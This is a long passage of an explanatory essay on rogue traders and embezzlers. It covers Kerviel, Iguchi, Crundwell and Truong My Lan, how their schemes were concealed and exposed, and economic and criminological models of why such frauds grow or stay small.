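The bank had no checks on cancelled or modified trades, trades with deferred start dates, trades with placeholder counterparties, or positions that were large before netting. The inspectors thought such checks would probably have uncovered the fraud. Trading volumes had doubled in a year while the middle office was short of staff. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm the bank had hired to review the case, also found that control staff had not kept pace with trading, as Rob Davies (2008) reported in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

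The Banking Commission, then France's bank regulator, judged the bank more harshly. It fined Société Générale €4 million for breaches that included serious failures of supervision by managers, according to the Tribunal de Grande Instance de Paris. The regulator also said that earlier internal reviews had identified some of the weaknesses and that the bank had been slow to act on recommendations.

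### Cash without asking

Kerviel's positions required real margin, as Leeson's had at Barings. Leeson had to ask London for the money, but Société Générale's back office paid Kerviel's margin calls automatically, in one daily sum that covered many traders. The payments went to Fimat, a brokerage that the bank owned.

Kerviel's main trading book accounted for about a quarter of the deposits due to Fimat's Frankfurt office from April 2007, and for up to 60 per cent in early November. Société Générale found that Fimat's daily statement contained these figures, but the staff who received it only had to pay the total and did not know that one of the accounts was his alone. A monthly breakdown of the cost went to an executive five levels above him, but not to his manager or his manager's manager.

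Kerviel's manager received a daily cash balance for each trading book. At the end of 2007, Kerviel's book had a surplus of €1.3 billion, far more than his authorised work could explain. The surplus was a weaker clue than it now looks, because a trader could raise the balance by borrowing, and other books on the wider desk sometimes had balances as large.

### Excuses, forgeries and a suspected helper

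Kerviel invented explanations when people questioned his trades. In spring 2007, accountants asked about false trades worth tens of millions of euros, and he said the trades corrected the valuation of turbos that had hit their barriers. As proof, he supplied a Finnish-language description of some warrants. The figures in it matched his story, and according to the bank, nobody had time to check the rest.

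He also forged e-mails on seven occasions. They appeared to come from people at other banks, including Deutsche Bank and JP Morgan, or in one case from Société Générale's Italian office. Most supported trades that did not exist. He could write a message himself and forward it, so he did not have to break into anyone's account. The inspectors later searched the bank's e-mail archive and found that he had never received the originals.

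Kerviel took only four days' holiday in 2007. The head of the wider desk formally raised his lack of leave four times over 2006 and 2007, but accepted his explanations, which often referred to his father's death. Some banks make leave compulsory so that a colleague has to take over a trader's books.

In May 2008 the bank named Kerviel's trading assistant as a possible accomplice, although its interim report in February had found no sign of one. The assistant had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades, and seven of the nine suspicious provisions were under the assistant's login. On 31 December 2007 the assistant had also e-mailed Kerviel with the figure €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, which was very close to the hidden profit. The assistant worked for Kerviel every day but reported to the middle office and was meant to be the first check on his trades, a check that failed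 completely if the help was deliberate.

The courts never found that Kerviel's assistant knowingly helped him. Investigating judges placed the assistant under formal investigation in August 2008 for complicity in entering false data. Kerviel said the assistant must have known how much profit he was hiding, though not the size of the positions. The assistant denied knowingly helping him, and the case against the assistant was dismissed without trial. Some of the evidence is also consistent with an honest assistant entering whatever the trader asked for.

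### The letters from Eurex

Kerviel's false trades existed only in Société Générale's own records, so outsiders could see his real trades without them. On 7 November 2007 Eurex, the German exchange where he traded most of his futures, wrote to the bank's compliance department to ask about the strategy behind his trades and his use of Fimat. Compliance forwarded the letter to Kerviel and based its reply on the answers he drafted.

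Eurex was not satisfied and wrote again on 26 November, noting that Kerviel had bought more than 6,000 DAX contracts within two hours on 19 October. The contracts were worth nearly €1.2 billion, almost ten times the desk's limit, although purchases of that size could have been legitimate if he had offset them elsewhere. The bank's second reply included a table of the positions that the contracts supposedly offset, but Kerviel later admitted that he had made up the quantities.

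Kerviel's manager told investigators that he had not read Eurex's letter until the police showed it to him. The compliance department offered Eurex a conference call but got no response. According to the Tribunal de Grande Instance de Paris, Eurex was preparing a third letter when the bank discovered the fraud.

Fimat had also noticed that the income of the team handling Kerviel's orders was rising sharply, so it opened an internal inquiry in November. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the volumes, but Fimat's managers thought this premature. Kerviel had told his broker at Fimat that he was trading for a big client called "Matt", who did not exist. *SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice* (2008) noted that the bank found no evidence that the broker had colluded with him, contrary to earlier press reports.

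### How a false trade exposed the real ones

At the end of 2007 Kerviel needed a false loss of about €1.47 billion to cancel his hidden profit. He created it with eight forwards, which are like futures but are agreed privately between two parties. He first named ClickOptions, another company in the Société Générale group, as the counterparty. In early January he had the name changed to Baader, a small German broker, because the group compared accounts between its own companies and he wanted to avoid that check.

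This was a mistake because Société Générale had no collateral agreement with Baader. Large banks that trade privately with each other usually agree to hand over collateral as prices move, so that neither loses much if the other fails. Without such an agreement, Société Générale's software treated the forwards, which had a total face value of €80 billion, as an enormous exposure to a small firm.

The first alert came on 7 January 2008, in a daily report on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a trade will fail to pay. Kerviel gave an explanation, but the employee handling the alert later admitted not having understood it. On 9 January Kerviel cancelled the forwards and asked his assistant to enter a provision that would hide the profit instead. The alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

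But the accounting department had already received a copy of the data on 8 January, for a routine calculation of how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks at the year-end. The result came out on 15 January and showed that the forwards with Baader alone required more than €2 billion of capital. Cancelling the forwards could no longer settle the question, because the accountants had to explain a figure for 31 December.

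The accountants kept asking over the next three days. Kerviel claimed that one of their teams had approved the way he had recorded the trades, but that team could find no record of the approval. By a meeting on 17 January, he had learned that the missing collateral agreement was the problem, and he said there that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank. This change would have reduced the capital figure to about €390 million.

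The question reached the trading division on Friday 18 January. An employee there was surprised by the size of the trades and that the counterparty was a broker. Kerviel produced forged confirmations from Baader and Deutsche Bank. He traded another €3 billion of futures that day. On Saturday Société Générale contacted the Deutsche Bank trader named on the second forgery, who said he had made none of the trades.

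Managers called Kerviel back from Normandy and questioned him that night and on Sunday morning. He admitted only that the forwards whose apparent risk had set off the alert were fictitious, and that he had entered them to hide a profit of €1.4 billion. Meanwhile, colleagues searching the computer records found the €49 billion position he had built up since 2 January, which was now losing money.

The bank sold the position between Monday 21 and Wednesday 23 January, as share prices fell steeply. According to the Tribunal de Grande Instance de Paris, the paper loss was €2.7 billion when the selling began, and the bank lost another €3.6 billion before it finished. The bank put the total at €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the profit from 2007. By either figure for the gross loss, more than half came after the discovery.

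Kerviel argued that the bank should have waited a day before selling, because American markets were closed for a holiday on the Monday and there were fewer buyers. Maxime Kahn, the trader who carried out the sales, answered that he had orders to keep sales below 10 per cent of market volume, and that trading in the main contract was almost as heavy on the Monday as on the Wednesday.

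## How did some insiders last for a decade or more?

Leeson and Kerviel each hid unauthorised positions for about two and a half years. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader in New York, lost his employer's money in the markets and hid the losses for more than a decade. Rita Crundwell, who ran the finances of a small American city, stole from it for more than two decades. Truong My Lan, a Vietnamese property developer, secretly controlled a bank for about ten years and had it lend money to shell companies.

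### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa Bank

Iguchi joined the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, as an administrative clerk in 1976. According to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*, he became a trader in 1984 and took charge of the branch's business in US Treasury bonds in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995), he said when he pleaded guilty that the scheme began in 1983 with a $50,000 loss that he tried to win back. In his written confession, he said it began in 1984. By 1995 he had made some 30,000 unauthorised trades and lost about $1.1 billion.

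Iguchi could pay for these losses because he also ran the branch's custody department, which held Treasury securities for customers and for the bank. The Federal Reserve (1995) described the method in its charges against Daiwa, based largely on his confession. If he lost $10 million on a trade, he could sell $10 million of a customer's bonds, use the proceeds to cover the loss, and falsify the records so that the bonds still seemed to be there. He also had influence over the back office. Customers would still have expected interest on the bonds he had sold, and he seems to have raised at least some of that money by selling more bonds.

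Daiwa had deposited the securities with another New York bank, Bankers Trust, whose statements showed what was really left. Iguchi forged these statements. US prosecutors listed eleven forgeries in their charges, the first for November 1986 and the last for June 1995.

At Daiwa's branch, managers carried out monthly checks, internal auditors visited, and outside accountants came every three years. But the inspectors got the Bankers Trust statements through Iguchi's own department and compared them with the branch's ledger, so he could make the two agree. According to Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*, an Osaka court held in a shareholders' suit against Daiwa's directors that the inspectors should have asked Bankers Trust directly and that no other check could replace this one.

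The Osaka court did not blame the directors for failing to separate trading from record-keeping. The branch had rules on this when Iguchi started, and the court thought his methods were still too unclear to say that the rules were at fault. US regulators focused more on what the branch did, and they had good evidence that it ignored such rules. They criticised its controls in November 1992 and November 1993. During the 1992 examination, the branch moved securities traders to another office to mislead the examiners. In 1993 it told the Federal Reserve in writing that it had separated trading from custody, but Iguchi continued to oversee both.

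The Federal Reserve might have found Daiwa's losses in 1993, when its staff learned that the branch had deceived them. They prepared an enforcement action, but the Fed dropped it when Daiwa promised to fix the problems. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, admitted to senators that examiners had missed clues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’*.

### Daiwa's delay and its punishment

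Iguchi revealed the fraud himself, in a letter that Daiwa's president, Akira Fujita, received on 24 July 1995. He confessed to the trading, the sales and the forgeries. He later said he had feared that the losses, combined with a weak Japanese economy, could endanger the bank. The executive Fujita sent to New York took three days to confirm that securities were missing and that the loss was about $1.1 billion.

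US rules gave Daiwa 30 days to report a suspected crime. Fujita told Japan's Ministry of Finance on 8 August but did not tell the American authorities until 18 September. The directors wanted to record the whole loss in the accounts for the half-year ending in September. They later argued that they had followed the ministry's wishes, but the Osaka court found too little evidence that the ministry had told them to keep quiet.

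Meanwhile, Daiwa's managers continued the fraud. In August the branch forged its own Bankers Trust statement and drew up a false order to transfer $600 million of Treasury securities to the parent bank. Daiwa at first said it had let Iguchi sell securities two or three more times because it feared he might kill himself or run away, and because it needed his help to check the trades. In 1996 it admitted that it had directed him to continue the cover-up, Deseret News reported.

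American regulators ordered Daiwa to end its US banking business, which had offices in 11 states. Their joint statement, the FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995), gives the concealment from examiners as one reason and also cites a second hidden loss, of about $97 million, at Daiwa's New York trust company. Traders there had lost the money between about 1984 and 1987, and senior managers had helped to move the losses to affiliates abroad. Daiwa pleaded guilty to 16 criminal charges and paid a fine of $340 million, then the largest in any US criminal case. The Osaka court ordered directors to pay about $775 million in damages.

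A judge sentenced Iguchi to four years in prison and fined him $2 million. A former general manager of the branch got two months for helping with the cover-up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Trader Writes Tell-All Book*, Iguchi had also pocketed $570,000, partly to buy a cottage. He lost the bank about 2,000 times that amount.

### Rita Crundwell and the city of Dixon

Rita Crundwell used a much simpler method in Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 15,700 people. She had worked in its finance department since 1970, when she was still at school, and in 1983 she became comptroller, the official in charge of the city's money. The most detailed account of what she did is *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, which was published by the prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office and draws on her guilty plea.

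On 18 December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She called it "RSCDA – Reserve Fund", supposedly short for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, though the city had no such fund. She moved money from the city's other accounts into a genuine capital projects account, and from there into the secret account.

On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and paid both into the capital projects account. Later that day she wrote a cheque for the combined $350,000, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. To justify the payment, she made up an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. She then moved $225,000 to the account of her horse-breeding business, where it covered a cheque for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

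Crundwell produced 159 false invoices for the auditors. She collected the city's post herself so that nobody else would see the secret account's statements. When she was away, a relative or colleague collected the post and set aside any addressed to her.

Crundwell's thefts grew from $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008 and totalled $53,740,394. In the last six years she took an average of 28 per cent of the city's budget, according to the appeals court ruling in *United States v. Crundwell*, published on FindLaw. In budget meetings, she blamed the shortage of money on the economy and late state payments. The city cut its street department from nine people to six and, in the decade before her arrest, resurfaced only 65 blocks of its more than 100 miles of paved road.

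She did not hide her wealth. She owned about 400 horses on a salary of $80,000, and told colleagues that the horses paid for her way of life. In 2011 a city commissioner praised her for looking after every tax dollar "as if it were her own".

In the same year Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks' holiday. According to prosecutors, the employee filling in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements, found an unfamiliar account among them and showed it to the mayor, who told the FBI. The appeals court wrote that the statement had reached the mayor "by accident", which is consistent with the prosecutors' account if the court meant that nobody had been looking for a theft. The prosecutors' account also explains why her earlier absences had not exposed her. Sorting the post hid statements that arrived in Dixon, but it did not stop a colleague from requesting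 the full set.

The court thought others should have caught Crundwell long before. The auditing standards required spot checks of invoices and payments, which should have revealed the false ones. In over 20 years, the bank had not noticed that she was paying private bills from a city account. The bank and two auditors settled with the city of Dixon for about $40 million, and the sale of Crundwell's property raised another $10 million.

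A judge sentenced Rita Crundwell to 19 years and 7 months in prison. She moved to home confinement in 2021, and President Biden commuted her sentence in December 2024. WTTW News' *Dixon Officials Decry Commutation of Former Comptroller Rita Crundwell* (2024) quotes officials who were angry about the decision.

### Truong My Lan and Saigon Commercial Bank

Iguchi and Crundwell misused jobs that their employers had given them, whereas Truong My Lan, who chaired the property group Van Thinh Phat, secretly controlled the institution itself. She controlled Saigon Commercial Bank (SCB) through nominee shareholders, who held shares in their own names on her behalf. From 2012 to 2022, the bank made 2,500 loans under her control that cost it $27 billion, according to ABC News' *Death sentence for tycoon Truong My Lan upheld*. Much of the money went to shell companies, which exist on paper but do little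 or no real business.

News reports put the fraud at either $12.5 billion, the amount for which the court convicted her, or $27 billion, the damage to the bank. Even the lower figure was nearly 3 per cent of Vietnam's output in 2022.

Controlling a bank makes it unusually easy to hide theft from it, because the thief can disguise the theft as a loan. Emptying a cash account leaves a gap that has to be explained, whereas a loan puts a new asset of the same value on the books, the borrower's promise to repay. If the bank's own managers accept that promise at face value, the accounts balance even when the borrower cannot repay.

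SCB's managers approved a loan of 300 billion dong, very roughly $11 million, for each of two casual labourers who had no income to repay it, according to Dân trí's *Vụ cựu Chủ tịch BMC* (2026). The debt on the two loans later grew to more than 1,050 billion dong. The loans are at issue in a further prosecution, which centres on BMC, a building-materials company, and its former chairman. Investigators say that Lan broke lending rules here too, but they did not seek new charges against her because the courts had already tried her for it, according to Dân trí's *Vai trò của bà Trương Mỹ Lan đối với khoản thiệt hại* (2026).

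Lan had her own people in the bank. Her former assistant Nguyen Thi Thu Suong served as SCB's chair, and police now want Suong over a loan that cost the bank 12,000 billion dong, according to Dân trí's *Gây thiệt hại 12.000 tỷ đồng, trợ lý bà Trương Mỹ Lan* (2026). A bank's chair is normally among the people best placed to stop an outsider from giving orders to its staff.

During at least part of this time, the Ho Chi Minh City branch of Vietnam's central bank had four teams monitoring SCB, but they missed many irregular loans to BMC and other companies, Tuyet Mai (2026) reported in *Vụ thất thoát gần 20.000 tỉ*. Investigators called this a failure of responsibility, though not a crime. The monitors were not necessarily corrupt, since they may have relied on loan files that SCB's staff had prepared, much as Daiwa's inspectors relied on Iguchi's department. But the courts also convicted Lan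 of bribery.

Police arrested Lan in October 2022. The first trial, in 2024, had 86 defendants, including her husband and her niece, the chief executive of Van Thinh Phat (Fortune, 2024). Lan's lawyer said she had not meant to break the law or harm depositors. *Death sentence upheld for Van Thinh Phat chairwoman Truong My Lan* (Thai Ha, 2024) reports that the court sentenced her to death for embezzlement, 20 years for bribery and 16 years for breaking lending rules. Appeal judges upheld the death sentence that December but said a court could reduce it to life imprisonment if she repaid three quarters of the money.

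In a second case, she received a combined 30 years on appeal for a $1.2 billion bond fraud, money laundering and illegal transfers abroad, according to Nguyen's *Property mogul Truong My Lan escapes life sentence in $1.2B bond fraud* (2025). In June 2025 Vietnam abolished the death penalty for eight crimes, including embezzlement, and her lawyer told AFP that her sentence would become life imprisonment, Fortune (2025) reported. By November 2026 she was serving that life sentence, according to Tiền Phong's *Vì sao bị tuyên án tử hình, bà Trương Mỹ Lan* (2026). She must also repay 7,463 billion dong in the BMC case, according to Thanh Hà's *Bà Trương Mỹ Lan không bị xử lý hình sự* (2026).

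### What let them last

Iguchi, Crundwell and Lan each controlled both the money and the records that would have shown it was missing. For Iguchi and Crundwell, another bank held an accurate record throughout, and anyone in authority could have asked for it. They avoided detection because such requests went through them. Lan did not need to intercept anything if the same people approved the loans and vouched for them.

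The host institutions could also absorb the losses for a long time. Daiwa still expected to make a profit in the year it revealed the $1.1 billion loss. Dixon could hardly afford to lose 28 per cent of its budget to Crundwell, but a city can let its roads decay for years without going bankrupt, and she had a believable excuse for the shortage. The fraud at SCB could continue for as long as the bank had money to lend. By contrast, the exchange where Leeson traded demanded cash every day, and the sums soon exceeded what Barings had.

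Long service made people less likely to ask questions. Iguchi had been at the branch for 19 years when he confessed, and Crundwell had been in her department for about four decades. Iguchi wrote in his memoir that his managers knew so little about trading that he made unauthorised $100 million trades by telephone in front of them. He had an interest in making them look foolish, but they did leave him in charge of custody after promising regulators that they would not. Trust also made it easy for insiders to stay at work without a break. Helfer told the Senate in *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995) that examiners had repeatedly complained that staff at Daiwa's trust company were not taking two uninterrupted weeks of leave. Kerviel also took hardly any leave.

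The cases differ most in how many people knew. Crundwell seems to have worked alone. Iguchi's managers helped deceive examiners about the branch's controls, but there is no good evidence that they knew of his losses before the letter. Lan's scheme needed many managers to sign loans. A secret shared so widely would normally leak, but each manager might have seen only a few loans, and an employee who objected would have had to complain to superiors whom Lan had helped put in their jobs.

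### Did any of them keep power after discovery?

Crundwell lost everything she had built up. The FBI arrested her in April 2012, some months after the mayor's call, and she agreed to the sale of her horses and houses. The scandal also led voters to remove the mayor and the whole council in 2015 and adopt a more professional form of administration.

Iguchi came closer for the eight weeks after his confession, when Daiwa's executives needed his knowledge of the trades and his silence. They kept him in place, had him sell more securities and, by his own account, offered him a position in Japan. Their need for him gave him some leverage over the bank, but they were also using him, and his leverage ended once Daiwa told the American authorities.

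Lan is the hardest case because for ten years she could decide who ran the host and what it did with its money, a power most dishonest employees never get. But her control does not seem to have survived her arrest. In November 2026 SCB's chief executive, Pham Quang Tien, became its chairman, according to Dân trí's *Ngân hàng SCB có tân chủ tịch* (2026). The next month prosecutors indicted 27 people in the BMC case, including several former SCB leaders, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Truy tố cựu Chủ tịch Công ty BMC* (2026). Lan had controlled the bank but not the police or the courts, which could remove her once they acted.

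None of the three turned their access into power that lasted after the authorities found out. Court records are a poor place to look for someone who did, because an insider who had also captured the prosecutors would probably never stand trial. Lan is also an imperfect model for an insider who starts with nothing, because she already headed a company with some of the most prestigious buildings in Ho Chi Minh City. Iguchi started as a clerk and Crundwell as a schoolgirl with a job at city hall, and neither tried to take over the institution that employed them.

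## Why do some hidden schemes explode while others stay small?

Toshihide Iguchi's hidden loss at Daiwa began, by his account, at $50,000 and reached $1.1 billion, about 22,000 times as much. Rita Crundwell's yearly thefts from Dixon grew about 32-fold over 17 years, but she could have held them level in any of those years. Iguchi could have stopped trading, but the loss would still have been there, so he kept betting to get rid of it. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking ever larger risks to win back a loss that would be ruinous if revealed.

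### Betting to get back to zero

A bank may forgive a trader who loses $50,000 and reports it the same afternoon, but it is much less likely to forgive one who falsifies records to hide the same loss. Once the records are false, discovery means losing the job and perhaps going to prison, whether the hidden loss is £20 million or £200 million. Further losses therefore fall almost entirely on the bank, while a big enough win lets the trader delete the false entries and carry on.

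Suppose a trader is hiding a £20 million loss and bets on fair coin tosses to recover it, each time staking the full hidden loss. Each lost bet doubles the hidden loss. The trader stops after the first win, which clears the loss, or after five bets.

| Defeats in a row | Hidden loss (£m) | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 160 | 1 in 8 |
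| 4 | 320 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 640 | 1 in 32 |

On average, 31 of every 32 traders who try this win back their losses, and probably nobody notices them. The other loses £640 million, far more than the capital Barings had at the start of 1995.

The bets make no money on average, despite those odds. The trader has a 31/32 chance of gaining £20 million and a 1/32 chance of losing another £620 million, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both £19.375 million. Allowing a sixth or seventh bet would not help, because each extra bet halves the chance of disaster and doubles its size. *Notes on Doubling Strategies* (McDonald, 2006) gives the exception, which is that a fair gamble has a positive expected value for someone who can play forever with unlimited funds. No bank can offer that, although a trader whose head office keeps sending cash may feel that it can.

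The gamble is a good one for the trader personally, because the loss would probably be discovered otherwise, and gambling gives a 97 per cent chance of keeping the job. In *How to make a million*, the mathematician Armstrong writes that a rogue trader hardly cares about a very rare catastrophe, because other people will probably have to deal with it. Armstrong adds that such a strategy can appear risk-free when measured with regulators' tools. For example, a measure that ignores the worst 5 per cent of outcomes would show the coin-tossing strategy as a certain gain of £20 million.

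Betting more after a loss can also make a trader look skilled. Dimitrov and Shafer (2025), in *The martingale index*, imagine an executive who invests, say, £1 million in a project. The project has a one-in-four chance of gaining £1 million straight away. Otherwise the executive has to put in another £3 million, and then has a two-thirds chance of ending £1 million ahead and a one-third chance of losing all £4 million. Three quarters of such projects make money and the average return is 12.5 per cent, yet the average project loses £250,000. The average return is misleading because it gives a 100 per cent gain on £1 million the same weight as a 100 per cent loss on £4 million.

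### How closely the traders followed the pattern

In *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek looked for this kind of betting in Leeson's trades. They used daily prices and volumes from the exchanges, since a trader who buys more as prices fall should push up volume after falls but not after rises. They found signs of such a trader, but market-wide figures cannot identify anyone, so they could only say that it was probably Leeson. The records of his own positions in the final weeks are better evidence, because they show that he bought much more when prices fell and sold some holdings when they rose. His straddles also tended to bring frequent small gains and rare large losses, even when he did not raise the stakes.

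According to Brown and Steenbeek, Leeson always recovered his losses until October 1993. In the memoir they quote, he describes getting out of the £6 million hole that July and thinking he would never go through such tension again. But he was using account 88888 again on the Monday morning, and writes that "it became an addiction". Going back greatly increased his risk, because the five-bet gamble has a 1 in 32 chance of disaster when run once, but disaster becomes slightly more likely than not over 22 runs.

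Iguchi fits the doubling pattern less well. If he had doubled his total loss each time, 15 losses in a row would have taken it from $50,000 to more than $1.1 billion. He made some 30,000 unauthorised trades over more than a decade, so he must usually have staked less than he had already lost, or won often enough to slow the growth. Gambling for resurrection can therefore last a long time if the bets are small enough and nobody demands cash. Leeson's gambling ended much faster. Singapore's inspectors estimated that stopping him at the end of January 1995 would have limited the loss to about a quarter of the final figure.

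The traders may not have calculated any of this. Brown and Steenbeek also cite psychological research finding that people take greater risks to escape losses than to secure gains. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using trading records because both predict larger bets after a loss.

### Taking the money out

An embezzler who spends the stolen money is not trying to win back a loss. Crundwell needed enough to pay for her horses and houses, and a fall in the market could not multiply that sum overnight. Her thefts took 17 years to grow 32-fold, which takes five bets in the coin-tossing example.

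Some thefts do grow by themselves. Iguchi seems to have sold more bonds to pay the interest on those he had already sold. If a thief has to steal more to cover interest of 7 per cent a year, the missing amount doubles in about ten years, even if the thief steals for no other reason. The Dixon theft did not have to grow this way, because nobody expected interest on the missing money.

Looting is extracting value from an institution one controls, even though this will bankrupt it. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) models this to explain the collapse of many American savings and loans, or thrifts, in the 1980s. These were lenders that took government-insured deposits. The model compares V*, the most the firm can be worth if its owners run it well, with M*, the most the owners can take out of it now. The owners do best by running the firm properly unless M* is greater than V*, in which case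 they do best by taking M* and letting the firm default on its debts.

Suppose a thrift would be worth $10 million if run honestly, but the rules let its owner pay out $15 million. The owner takes in more deposits, pays out the $15 million and leaves the government to repay the depositors. In the version of the model that allows for fraud, the owner also subtracts the expected cost of getting caught, including damage to reputation. Weak enforcement therefore makes looting more attractive even if the accounting rules stay the same.

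Once the owners have decided to loot, the firm's future earnings are worth nothing to them. They would accept a project that costs the firm $50 million next year if it let them take out an extra $1 million today, so the damage can be many times what they gain.

Lenders would normally refuse to finance this, but deposit insurance removed that obstacle. Because thrifts held so little capital, a small overstatement of returns was enough for the owners to recover their stake. Suppose the owners of a thrift put up $3 million to support $100 million of assets. If the accounts overstate the year's return by three percentage points, the owners can pay themselves $3 million of imaginary profit. They then have their whole stake back, while the books still show the required capital.

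Property lending was a good source of imaginary profit. In the extreme cases that Akerlof and Romer describe, a thrift lent a developer enough to buy land, put up a building, take a fee and pay the first few years of interest on the loan. When the developer paid that interest, the thrift booked its own money as income. The developer had put in no money and could walk away. Some of the completed buildings in Texas were so bad that they had to be bulldozed.

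Economists had usually explained the thrift crisis as gambling for resurrection. Akerlof and Romer object that a gambler wants the firm to survive and would therefore check borrowers, since bad loans reduce the winnings. Many thrifts did not even have borrowers fill in an application form. This is strong evidence against gambling at those thrifts, though the paper relies heavily on legal cases, which would mostly miss looting that was lawful or impossible to prosecute.

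Saigon Commercial Bank looks more like these thrifts than like Barings. A bank that hoped to be repaid would not have lent millions of dollars to labourers with no income. It is less clear that Truong My Lan expected the bank to fail. Leeson and Kerviel could not loot their banks, because the profits of their trades belonged to the banks and the two men could share in them only through bonuses.

### What embezzlers told Donald Cressey

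These models assume that the insider is willing to cheat. The American criminologist Donald Cressey wanted to know how people who had taken a job honestly came to steal from their employer. *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (Cressey, 1952) reports that he interviewed about 125 prisoners in Illinois, California and Indiana, repeatedly and at length, over two years. He included only people who had accepted their position of trust in good faith.

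Cressey concluded that three things had to come together. *Challenges to the fraud triangle* (Lokanan, 2015) summarises them as financial pressure that the person feels unable to share with anyone, an opportunity to relieve it by abusing a position of trust, and a rationalisation. A rationalisation is a description of the act, such as "borrowing", that lets people keep thinking of themselves as honest. Auditors and fraud investigators now call this the fraud triangle, although Cressey never did. *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (2021) counts 8,584 studies and papers that refer to it, and the main American standard on how auditors should look for fraud has drawn on it since 2002.

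The interviews suggested that their jobs gave the prisoners the opportunity to embezzle. All but one said that anybody in their position would have had the technical skill to do the same. An accountant told Cressey that he had learned all he needed at school and at work, partly from lessons on how to detect embezzlement. Kerviel learned in much the same way from his time in the middle office.

Later researchers have found the pressure element the weakest. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, interviewed 25 men in US federal prisons for crimes committed at work. About half mentioned no problem that they could not share, but the evidence for rationalisation was strong. Others have kept the pressure element by widening it. Lokanan lists studies that count gambling, resentment at work and a taste for luxury as pressures, but if almost any motive qualifies, the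 theory rules out very little. Lokanan instead criticises the triangle for blaming fraud on individual morals and neglecting the organisation and society around the person.

A prisoner who describes the theft as borrowing may have thought of it that way at the time or only afterwards, and it is hard to tell which from an interview years later. Eugene Soltes, who investigated convicted executives for a book, found that they seemed to have decided to commit crimes "with little thought or reflection", according to Fin24's *Why They Do It*. Cressey also did not compare his prisoners with employees who had secret debts and access to cash but did not steal. He left out people who took a job intending to steal, but Green (1993), in *White-Collar Crime and the Study of Embezzlement*, thinks a full theory should cover them.

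The fraud triangle was meant to explain why people start, but the kind of problem they have also affects what happens next. If a clerk steals $10,000 to pay off a secret debt, the debt is gone, and the clerk may have no reason to steal again. A trader with a hidden loss also has a problem they cannot share, but trying to recover the loss often makes it bigger.

### Kerviel's hidden profits

In July 2007, Kerviel was hiding a loss of more than €2 billion, and he had the same reason as Leeson to keep betting, which was to win the money back. By 31 December he was hiding a profit of nearly €1.5 billion and had almost no open futures. He no longer had a loss to recover, yet within three weeks he had built his largest position.

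Société Générale at first suspected that Kerviel had been trying to lose his earlier profit. Its lawyer said the January trades were "possibly to hide the previous gain", according to The Irish Times' *Kerviel 'was trying to conceal €1.4bn profit'*. Lichfield (2008), in *'Rogue trader' breaks his silence*, thought the police transcript confirmed this, but the words it quotes show only that Kerviel was afraid to declare the profit. The theory is also implausible, because nobody can arrange to lose a chosen amount on share-index futures without knowing which way the market will go. If prices had risen, Kerviel would have had an even larger profit to hide.

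Kerviel's bonus explains his declared profits better than his hidden ones. International Business Times' *Kerviel's Motives Come to Light* reports that his fixed salary was €48,000 and that the bank offered him a €300,000 bonus for 2007, so he had good reason to want strong declared results. Société Générale found that he had used about €39 million of the hidden gains to cover a €36 million loss on unauthorised share trades and to improve his declared results. But he was already hiding about 34 times the €43 million he declared for the year, and hiding another billion would not have raised his bonus.

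Kerviel also wanted to be admired. He told police that he hid his actions to look like an "exceptional trader", according to RNZ's *Rogue Trader Charged* (2008). In the testimony that Lichfield published, Kerviel said that colleagues had looked down on his degree and his years in the middle office, and that his main aim was to make money for the bank. Brown and Steenbeek point out that Leeson's false profits had made him a star by the end of 1993. Some of his hidden losses therefore came from keeping up that reputation. Kerviel's hidden billions are harder to explain this way, because nobody could admire him for a profit he kept secret.

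The remaining motive is habit. Kerviel described a "snowball effect", and his positions grew after gains as well as losses, partly because he treated the hidden profit as a cushion for the next bet. Habit fits the size of his last position better than the other motives do, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes largely from Kerviel explaining himself to the authorities, and "habit" partly just restates that he kept going.

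### Which motives bring a scheme into the open

The motive most likely to expose a scheme is the wish to win back a loss. Each failed bet leaves more to recover, and if the bets are in futures, the exchange demands more cash as they lose money. The wish to look exceptional adds to the strain, because this year's false profit becomes the standard for next year. Leeson reported a profit of £8.8 million for 1993 and had to invent a much larger one for 1994. Habit is dangerous mainly because it keeps traders from stopping while they are ahead, as Leeson could have done in July 1993 and Kerviel on New Year's Eve 2007.

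Looting also tends to be discovered, because the institution eventually cannot pay its creditors. But the looter planned for that, or at least did not mind, and only needs to keep the secret until the money is out of the institution.

Stealing to spend can go unnoticed for much longer, as long as the thief's wants grow more slowly than the host's ability to bear the loss. That changes if the thief starts gambling with the money in the hope of paying it back. Some of the "borrowers" Cressey met believed they had never taken more than they could cover from their own resources, so they did not think of themselves as criminals. Cressey met them in prison, so he would have missed any others who borrowed as cautiously and put the money back before anyone looked.

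## Did the employers look away?

Jérôme Kerviel and Société Générale disagree about how he was able to break the bank's trading rules for so long. The bank says its controls had weaknesses but failed because he skillfully evaded them with lies and forgeries. Kerviel says his superiors knew and let him continue while he made money. French courts dealt with this dispute in various forms until 2021, so his case is the best one for testing the two explanations.

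### Kerviel's claim that his superiors knew

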